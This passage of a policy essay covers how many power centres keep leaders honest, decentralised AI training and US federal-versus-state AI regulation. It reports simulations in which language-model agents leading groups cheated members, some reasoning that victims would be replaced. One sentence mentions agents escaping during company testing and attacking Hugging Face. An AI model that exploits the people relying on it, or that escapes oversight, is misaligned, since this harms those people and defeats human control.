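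| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m | Number of members in the group, including the leader | To be found |
| κ | Fixed cost of the group in each round | 100 |
| d | What the leader gains, and the victim loses, in each round of cheating | 1 |
| δ | Chance that the arrangement continues after each round | 0.9 |
| L | Rounds for which members must stay before they can leave | 5 |
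| α | Chance that the victim detects the cheating and leaves at the next opportunity | 0.5 or 0.1 |

A leader who cheats one member from the start gains d in each of the L rounds. Since the arrangement may end early, the expected total is d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ), or 4.095 in the example.

If the victim leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/[m(m − 1)] in every later round. The expected loss is therefore αδ^L/(1 − δ) times that increase. In a group of nine with α = 0.5, the leader's share rises from 11.1 to 12.5 and the expected loss is 4.101, just enough to make cheating a bad idea. In a group of 30, the share rises only from 3.33 to 3.45 and the expected loss is 0.34.

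The leader stays honest only while the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which means:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / [d(1 − δ^L)]

With α = 0.5 the right-hand side is about 72.1, so the largest honest group has nine members, since 9 × 8 = 72 and 10 × 9 = 90. Thirty people who all want an honest leader therefore need at least four groups. If victims detect cheating and leave only 10% of the time, the largest honest group has four members and the thirty people need at least eight groups.

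Groups can also be too small. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use ℓ for what each member loses by giving up control over their own decisions. Joining a group of m members is worthwhile only if the saving, κ − κ/m, is at least ℓ. If ℓ = 60, a group needs at least three members, so 30 people can form at most ten groups.

More than one centre is necessary in these examples because leaving is slow and victims often miss the cheating. The result changes a lot if leaving becomes faster or victims notice the cheating more often.

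| Chance of detection and exit (α) | Rounds before members can leave (L) | Largest honest group | Centres needed for 30 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 |

Letting members leave after every round helps more than perfect detection, and with both, a single centre can serve all 30 members. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add that audits, legal penalties and damage to a leader's reputation can also keep a larger group honest. The model therefore shows how much other checks must do in place of the threat of leaving if there is only one centre, but it doesn't prove that power must have many centres.

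Most citizens can't escape a bad national AI regulator without emigrating, so α is close to zero. When α is zero, the possibility of leaving doesn't keep a group of any size honest, so elections, courts and outside inspection have to do that instead. A state regulator is only a little easier to leave, whatever its value as a place to experiment.

Who can leave also matters. The model includes the payoffs of leaders and members but omits harm to outsiders. If the members are AI companies and the leader is their regulator, the freedom to leave protects the companies, and the regulator might keep them by ignoring dangers to everyone else. In the earlier example of five regional offices that each approve AI models, a developer that can choose its office is very well protected from unfair treatment, but the public has hardly any protection.

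### Thirty AI agents try it

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran simulations with AI agents in place of people. Each simulation had 30 agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, a small language model, and lasted 20 terms of five rounds. Between terms, agents could leave a group, join another or volunteer to lead one. Victims always detected cheating and left at the end of the term. The formula predicted that, with the costs the researchers chose, groups of three to seven members could be both honest and worth joining.

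Each of the five pairs of simulations had one run in which all 30 agents began under a single leader and one in which they began independently. Several centres, meaning at least two groups of the predicted size, existed in 55 of 100 terms after the centralised start and in 62 of 100 after the independent one. The groups didn't last, though. They grew because larger groups were cheaper, with one reaching 14 members, and then broke up as leaders cheated and victims left.

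Members did badly in both versions. After the first term, leaders cheated them 53% of the time following a centralised start and 42% following an independent one. Leaders also kept about 92% of the savings from sharing costs after the independent start. After the centralised start they took 104%, so the other members, taken together, would have been slightly better off alone.

Cheating persisted because leaders could replace the members they lost. The formula assumes that a victim's place stays empty, but in the simulations new agents could join and former members often got the chance to return. Some leaders said they were counting on this when they explained their decisions.

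The researchers then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna had faced. Both almost always volunteered to lead, but Sol started new cheating in 42% of cases and Luna in 32%. When only Sol chose to cheat, most of its explanations mentioned that others would replace the victims, while most of Luna's mentioned the future harm from losing them. Even in groups small enough to be honest according to the formula, Sol cheated in 31% of cases and Luna in 21%.

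These results give only limited grounds for pessimism about human institutions. The researchers had told every agent to maximise its own payoff, and the agents had no courts, journalists or consciences to restrain them. Five pairs of simulations are also a small sample. But the results count against the idea that having several competing centres is enough to protect the people who depend on them. Those people also need to be able to leave, and a leader who drives them away has to be worse off as a result.

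Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also warn that separate centres may behave alike, as ten agencies might if they all used the same AI to assess models.

### Decentralisation inside shared rules

Chalmers supports decentralisation but thinks it works only within shared rules. He criticises groups, including the AI Now Institute, that he says want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. It is often unclear who belongs to such a community, and activists and academics may dominate its meetings. Communities that wanted to run their own small AI models would also need computing infrastructure, technical standards and someone to settle disputes about data. Chalmers doubts they could arrange all this by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money, skills and legal authority.

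His alternative is what Ostrom called nested enterprises, in which local bodies make most decisions and a higher body sets the rules they share. Farmers in eastern Spain have managed their water this way for close to a thousand years. Local associations divide the water within each canal, and a court in Valencia, which has met weekly for at least five centuries, settles disputes between associations.

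Applied to AI, this would leave most questions about use to bodies that know the work. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that depend on an unsafe tool, and a public hospital could refuse to buy it. Chalmers would leave a few questions, including the security of frontier models' weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to governments or to agreements between them. Hayek's concession about scientific knowledge suggests a similar division. Chalmers therefore accepts central authority over frontier risks, although he opposes a single set of rules for everything else.

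He admits that a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and that no number of professional bodies can change this. He hopes such bodies can at least force the companies to satisfy many customers and authorities, instead of capturing one regulator.

Another reader of the Cosmos Institute essay doubted that a medical board would dare to resist a powerful company just because it had the formal right to do so. If its members would lose referrals or face retaliation for refusing a product, they will probably find reasons to approve it. The shared rules would therefore have to protect the people who refuse, and the authority enforcing those rules would need enough power to stand up to the largest AI companies.

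## Whether AI can be built and run without a centre

Some opponents of central oversight think even a well-designed authority would fail, because models, chips and expertise have already spread to so many people that no government could enforce its rules. Regulation would then burden only the companies that obey it.

Whether AI can be built and run without a centre depends on the activity. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, but training a new one is much harder to disperse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates the work across several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their own computers without a central coordinator. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but decentralised training would be far harder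 to regulate.

### Running open models

The claim that AI can be built and run without a centre is most convincing for models that anyone can download. The two open models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months, based on external data. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards because nobody controls access.

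Suppose a closed model released on 1 January can find a new kind of software flaw. If the gap between closed and open models in cyber skills stays the same, an open model with similar skills could be released between May and August. A government that restricts the closed model gains time to prepare before then, but it can't recall the open model once people have downloaded it.

Many users can download a model but lack the hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek v3, needs 671 gigabytes of memory, about twenty times what a top gaming card has. Kryś and colleagues point out that running models at scale takes specialised hardware, which is usually in large data centres and costs more than most people can afford. A government can regulate the owners of those data centres, but it would find it much harder to stop a small group that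 needs to run only one copy of a model for a short time.

Chinese companies trained both of the open models in AISI's comparison. If such companies stopped publishing weights, people who wanted a better open model would have to train it themselves.

### Why training needs fast links

Developers normally train a model on thousands of chips in one data centre. Several times a second, the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights and share it with one another, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains.

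Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large AI model across many computers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), computers with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second would need about eight days to exchange a single update to a model the size of DeepSeek v3. Training the model takes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges would take roughly 5,000 years.

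Low-communication methods reduce how often the computers exchange updates and how much they send. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with those from the other sites. That would cut the 5,000 years to ten, and sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it further to about 15 months. Other methods send only the most important changes, or let the chips keep working during an exchange.

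These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

Contributors can also divide the model itself, so that each computer holds only a few of its layers. A gaming card can then help train a model that is too large for its memory, but the computers have to keep passing intermediate results to one another. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compresses those results about a hundredfold. The system also has to keep working when people leave without warning. In one 40-day run, computers joined 669 times and left 607 times.

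The later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, suits scattered computers better because they can generate attempts separately. Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, using more than 800 nodes (participating computers or groups of them). However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, for reasons that remain unclear.

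### The largest decentralised runs

The table compares four of the largest runs so far. The compute column uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested the first three models in the same way, while Avraham and colleagues compared theirs with a centralised run.

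| Project | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Contributors | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved only; up to 14 nodes | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved only | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open; at least 70 over the run, up to 20 at a time | 67.1% on MMLU |
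| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open; 330 nodes, mostly consumer hardware | Close to the centralised run, at 63% of a data centre's efficiency |

Covenant-72B was a big step forward for decentralised training. It scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-70B, a centrally trained model of similar size that got 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much data. The computers that trained Covenant-72B spent only 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of training. But Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, so the best decentralised model performed about as well as a centralised one more than two and a half years older.

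Decentralised developers are even further behind in compute. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that their largest training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much compute to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in both Biden's 2023 order and China's proposed export rules.

### Whether the networks can catch up

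Brukhman (2026) claims in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that a decentralised network of contributors is training "frontier-scale" models and closing the gap faster than the United States or China. The compute figures contradict the claim about scale. The claim about closing the gap has some basis, because Epoch AI finds that decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

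The latest runs suggest slower progress. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the compute used rose about eightfold in 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but decentralised training will never catch up with frontier training if it grows only as fast.

At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is similar to the computing used to train GPT-4-generation models, but only a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn that such figures don't translate directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work. Bitcoin is a more hopeful comparison because its computing equipment is worth about $30 billion, which Epoch AI calculates would pay for a frontier-scale run by 2025 standards. But Bitcoin miners bought their machines to make money, so a training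 network of that size would have to offer comparable rewards.

Pluralis Research, the company that built Agora, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that decentralised training faces no core technical obstacle. Epoch AI is also optimistic about the technology but doubts that the networks will gather enough compute this decade. The largest companies can adopt any method that works well and run it on far more hardware. Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project than INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting.

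### One owner, several sites

Leading companies already split training across several data centres. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, according to Kryś and colleagues. The main reason is that few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but thinks developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

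Each site in that example would use more than 800 megawatts on average, about as much as 670,000 homes. A government would notice sites that large. The company would still control the whole run, so a regulator would know whom to ask about it.

### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry tries to divide training among institutions instead of individual volunteers. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched it in April with Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. LeCun complains that most of the world downloads finished models while almost nobody helps shape them.

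Each partner trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the updated weights. A central team combines the updates, and every partner can then build its own version of the improved model. A hospital could contribute without sending patients' records abroad. If many owners of private data joined, the project might be able to train on data that even the richest companies lack.

The first results, in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), were mixed. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving their data, and local training continued when a partner lost its connection. But when the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse, which is a problem for a project that depends on infrequent communication. The Indian site also had better hardware than the Australian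 one, so it finished early and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but had no significant effect on its behaviour in open-ended use.

The AI Alliance plans to build a small model of its own by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale effort could follow from summer 2027 if the project gets enough compute, data and money. Tapestry would be fairly easy to regulate because its partners are known institutions with a central technical team. Each government could regulate the partners in its own country, but none would have authority over all of them.

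### Who controls the networks?

Even networks that anyone can join depend on a few suppliers and organisers. Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to Covenant-72B to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which almost no one has at home. Contributors exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator program scored the updates and chose which to include. Pluralis-8B accepted ordinary gaming cards, but a single program called the Authorizer admitted each computer, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the run. A government wanting to inspect either project would have had an obvious company to contact.

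Dependence on chip makers can be more direct. Marin is an open project whose latest training run the public can watch live, but the run depended on donated compute. Its 535-billion-parameter model needs about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, by the same estimate as in the table. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a "generous gift of compute" from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori.

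Founders and large token holders can also have a lot of power. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in tokens. Covenant AI, which developed Covenant-72B, left the network in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three-person group that manages upgrades and of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects.

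Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's projects, which changed the payments as anyone's trades would. He didn't answer the accusation about upgrades. Even if his account is accurate, a rich investor can reduce a project's income by selling its tokens.

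### Which oversight tools still work

Kryś and colleagues worry most about a future network with no organiser, because nobody could shut down a model that ran on it. As of 2025, no training network ran entirely without an organiser, and the 2026 runs still depended on validators and company services. Pluralis wants to prevent any participant from ever holding a complete copy of a model. That would make leaks less likely, but it might leave nobody able to hand the model over for testing.

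| Tool | Open weights already released | One owner, several sites | Many contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Too late for these models, though tests of closed models warn what open ones may soon do | Still works | Works while a company organises the run |
| Shutting down a model | Can't reach every copy | Still works | Harder, and perhaps impossible without an organiser |
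| Thresholds for training compute | No effect on existing copies | Still work if the owner has to report the whole run | Weaker, because no single party may be responsible for the whole run |
| Export controls on chips | Limit how widely people can run the models | Still limit the total compute | Still limit the total compute |

Oversight is therefore mostly unenforceable for open models that people have already downloaded, but it can be enforced for frontier training in 2026. Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce how many are needed. Laws against misuse still apply to anyone the authorities can identify.

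Decentralised training does limit which models governments can regulate. As Epoch AI points out, rules that governments enforce through large data centres can't control models small enough for a scattered network to train. Those models will become more capable as developers learn to do more with the same compute. A fixed compute threshold would then miss increasingly powerful models, so governments would have to keep adjusting it or judge models by capability.

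## Dividing oversight between national and state governments

In a federal country, the national government and a state government may both want to set the rules for the same AI model. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override the states' rules or let them set stricter ones. Until Congress decides, state laws apply, and the largest AI developers already have to follow several of them.

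### One developer under two laws

Suppose that a state requires AI developers to have a yearly outside audit and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and that Congress is considering a weaker law, which requires no audit and allows 15 days for a report. The table shows what a developer would have to do in that state and in a state with no AI law of its own.

| Arrangement | Duties in the strict state | Duties in a state with no AI law |
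| --- | --- | --- |
| No federal rule | Yearly audit; report within 72 hours | None |
| Weak federal floor | Yearly audit; report to the state within 72 hours and to the federal government within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| Weak federal ceiling | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| Federal ban on state rules, with nothing in their place | None | None |

In the first two rows, people in other states also benefit from the strict state's law, because a developer that sells one model nationwide can't have it audited for one state only.

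The laws are harder to compare when neither is stricter on every point. If the federal law required reports within 24 hours but still required no audit, a floor applied rule by rule would hold the developer to the federal deadline and the state audit requirement. If the floor compared whole laws, a court would have to decide whether the audit requirement outweighs a deadline that is 48 hours shorter. A bill that overrides only "less stringent" state laws should specify whether to compare individual rules or whole laws.

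### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and managing the most serious risks of its models. Tam's *United States* also mentions a narrower law in Connecticut.

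| State | Main duties | When they apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | From January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Adds a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits from 2028 |
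| Connecticut | Provide internal channels for reporting risks; protect whistleblowers | Not a full safety-framework law |

California and New York rely on disclosure, and neither state has to approve a model before its release. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the level above which the fullest duties apply. Embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, because a company that breaks its own published plan has to explain why.

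Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helped make important decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. It would have affected employers and banks as well as AI developers. Colorado postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that focuses on telling people when an automated system has helped make a decision about them.

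### Attempts to override the states

President Trump couldn't cancel these laws by executive order, because such an order directs federal agencies and doesn't bind the states. His order of 11 December 2025 instead called for the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June 2026 the campaign had stalled in the courts.

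The legal grounds were weak. A state that lost its broadband money could argue that Congress had never attached this condition to the money. The task force could argue that a state law interferes with trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all the farms affected were in other states.

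The administration therefore needed Congress, and in March 2026 it published a framework for Congress to enact. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that a single national framework would "avoid a patchwork". NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that several Republican state legislators were unimpressed. Angela Paxton of Texas also dislikes a patchwork, but wants states to keep their powers until a strong federal law exists. Tracy Pennycuick of Pennsylvania said that states notice problems first and can act faster. A strong federal law that barred states from going further would satisfy Paxton but not Pennycuick, because states would still lose the ability to respond to new problems.

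Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered such a bargain in June with a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, for three years the act would bar state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not general laws or laws about the use of AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors.

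*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, presented this as raising the leading state laws to national standards, which is mostly fair. The draft's deadlines for incident reports, 15 days or 24 hours, match California's, and Broadband Breakfast reports that auditors would check compliance every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. At first, the draft would have required more of developers than any state law. But the federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

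The draft's line between development and use would have treated state rules with the same purpose differently. Pennycuick has sponsored a bill that requires companies to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm. It looks like a rule about use, so it would probably remain in force, even if companies could only comply reliably by retraining the model. But the draft would have blocked a state rule on how to train the model for the same purpose. It would also have kept states from overseeing testing inside AI companies. A month later, agents escaped during such testing and attacked Hugging Face.

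Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Liz Shuler, the head of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, rejected any attempt to limit the states' power to act, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

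In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) took the less common position that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but would do more harm than good as written because of its sweeping preemption. He wanted Congress to fix it instead of dropping it. People who agree about every safety rule in the draft could still disagree with him about whether those rules are worth the loss of state power.

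### The July bill

The July version of the FRONTIER Act took less power from the states. It barred them from legislating on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but left them free to legislate on other aspects of development. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. It lists no expiry date for the ban, so the states might have lost these powers permanently. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

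The July bill also changed which companies would face the heavier duties. It would count a company as a large developer if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and has at least $50 million in revenue. A company that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years and has $400 million in annual revenue would therefore qualify, although the June draft would have excluded it. The new test fits the danger better, because a company can build a powerful model before it has many customers.

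The July bill centralised the power to make rules but not the power to enforce them. A state attorney general could choose to receive incident reports and audit results, and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator, but not a state attorney general. If a president told federal officials to ignore a friendly company's violations, a state could still take the company to court. Even people who want a single set of rules therefore have a reason to support state enforcement.

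The bill would also have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have used export controls, as it did with Claude Fable 5, if such a risk was its reason for acting.

### The turn towards floors

After Democrats won both chambers in November, the bills in Congress left more power to the states. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The act would now override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to develop its own successors largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

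Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. The White House had helped defeat Utah's HB 286 earlier that year, so Republicans have their own reasons to defend state authority. Beyer says the three are still asking experts for advice on the text.

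The leading companies have mostly asked for something else. OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). National rules based on existing state laws would add little to these companies' obligations, because they already have to follow most of those rules. If Congress also barred states from setting stricter rules, the companies would avoid further requirements from states such as California.

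To pass a floor, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to join their 56 and reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes. He thinks the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto would be much harder to reach without weakening the bill. If Congress and the president can't agree, the states go on making rules and companies get no national standard (the first row of the table). Delay therefore favours people who want state regulation, and gives companies that want uniform rules a reason to accept stricter ones.

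Any sensible arrangement would keep some oversight national. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days, and sometimes 60, to examine new models before release. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. State testers would usually lack those clearances too.

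The House sent Gottheimer's bill to two committees, and Democrats disagree about whether AI should have its own committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues write that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports the idea. A single committee could build expertise and might reduce the number of places where a bill can stall, but lobbyists would also need to persuade fewer people.

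### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union's AI Act divides supervision between the EU and its 27 member states by type of AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Suppose a Spanish employer uses recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model, and the software keeps rejecting older applicants. A Spanish authority can investigate the software. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which can demand the information from the model's developer and must pass it on within 30 days. This fits Hayek's distinction quite well, because the national authority is closer to the employer and the AI Office can afford specialists who understand the model.

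The EU gives its members less freedom than a federal floor would give American states. The AI Act mostly sets a ceiling, so member countries generally can't add their own requirements for products it covers, although they can protect workers more strongly. And if the AI Office decides not to act against a model's developer, no national authority can enforce the rules on models in its place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was also designed to keep rules uniform, but it gave state attorneys general that backup role.

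National supervision also depends on how much effort each government makes. Many EU governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisory authorities. American states would probably vary just as much, since most have few officials who understand frontier models.

### The cost of fifty rulebooks

Companies complain most about the cost of obeying many different laws. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China. Neither her remark nor Kratsios's included an estimate of the cost, which is hard to measure because California's law is less than a year old and New York's hasn't taken effect.

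The cost of complying with several states' laws depends heavily on how much the laws overlap. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spends $2 million a year to obey one frontier law. If all fifty states had such laws and the developer had to start again for each one, it would pay $100 million a year, or 20% of its revenue. If it could reuse 90% of its work for each additional law, fifty laws would cost $11.8 million, or about 2.4% of revenue. Three laws with the same overlap would cost $2.4 million, or about 0.5%.

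The state laws overlap a lot so far. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft largely followed the states' definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk, so those definitions are probably similar. Many of the differences are also easy to comply with. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days can send both reports within 72 hours. A true conflict, where obeying one state's law means breaking another's, would be much worse, but Congress could override the rule that caused it without taking power from every state.

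Matt Schruers, the trade association head who wants one national standard, says that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. That is plausible for laws like Colorado's, which affect any company that uses AI to make decisions about people, but it is a poor argument for overriding frontier laws, whose main duties fall on a few very rich companies. Yet the June draft and the July bill would both have left state laws about the use of AI in place, so they would have relieved the companies best able to pay for compliance and done little for a small employer with staff in six states.

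Congress could instead override state laws about how AI is used, but local knowledge is most valuable for those laws. State officials who see an AI system harming tenants or patients can respond before most members of Congress have heard of the problem.

### Are the states really experimenting?

Defenders of state power often call the states laboratories of democracy, where one state can try a policy while the others watch. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* applies this description to state AI bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

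State laws have been useful models for federal AI legislation. California passed a transparency law, New York shortened the reporting deadline, Illinois added audits, and the federal bills borrowed from all three. Congress would have had far fewer state laws to draw on if the Senate had kept the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill.

State laws have been less useful for finding out what makes AI safer, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state. If California's law makes a model safer, Texans get the safer model too, so comparing the two states wouldn't show the law's effect. The laws are also so alike that they test only a narrow range of ideas. Researchers can compare the results of laws about AI in schools, because one state can require teachers to check an AI's grading while its neighbour doesn't.

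Oversight of frontier models is better compared over time. Once Illinois begins its audits in 2028, anyone can check whether the auditors find problems that companies had missed. A federal ceiling on state rules passed in 2027 could prevent this, although federal audits would provide similar evidence if they took place. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to matter for the rest of the country and for other governments. Congress may learn more from those choices than from the text of the law.

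### Would states compete to be lenient?

If companies can choose their regulator, states may offer weak rules to attract them. Europe has some experience of this under its data protection law, which usually has the country where a company has its main European office lead the supervision. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, and other regulators accused the Irish authority of being slow and soft. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, but only after a European board of regulators had instructed it to impose a fine.

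American frontier laws are harder to escape, because a developer that moves its headquarters to Texas must still follow New York's law unless it gives up its customers in New York. The states also seem to be under pressure at the moment to be tougher on the industry. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments. Colorado's retreat suggests that this could change, and a federal floor would limit how far any state could go to please the industry.

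### Should California decide for everyone?

A floor makes it more likely that some state will adopt a needed protection, but also that some state will adopt a harmful rule. Suppose each of the fifty states has a 2% chance of passing an AI law that does more harm than good. The chance that at least one does is 64%. A company may refuse to do business in a small state with a bad law, but it can't easily leave a large one. If only the five largest states can force a company to change its models for the whole country, the chance that at least one of them passes a harmful law is about 10%, still five times the risk from a national legislature with the same 2% chance.

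This resembles the case of several judges who can each block a project. A few large states could set national policy for people who can't vote in their elections. California has the most influence, because it has the most customers and is home to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A Texan who thinks California's AI law is foolish can do little about it, just as an Iowa pig farmer can't vote against California's pork rules.

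That is a fair complaint about democracy, but it doesn't justify a general ban on state laws. Congress can override a harmful state rule, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that a state rule would have prevented. This argument is weaker if Congress is too divided to correct anything, as Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, believes. But a deadlocked Congress also couldn't strengthen a weak federal standard that states weren't allowed to exceed.

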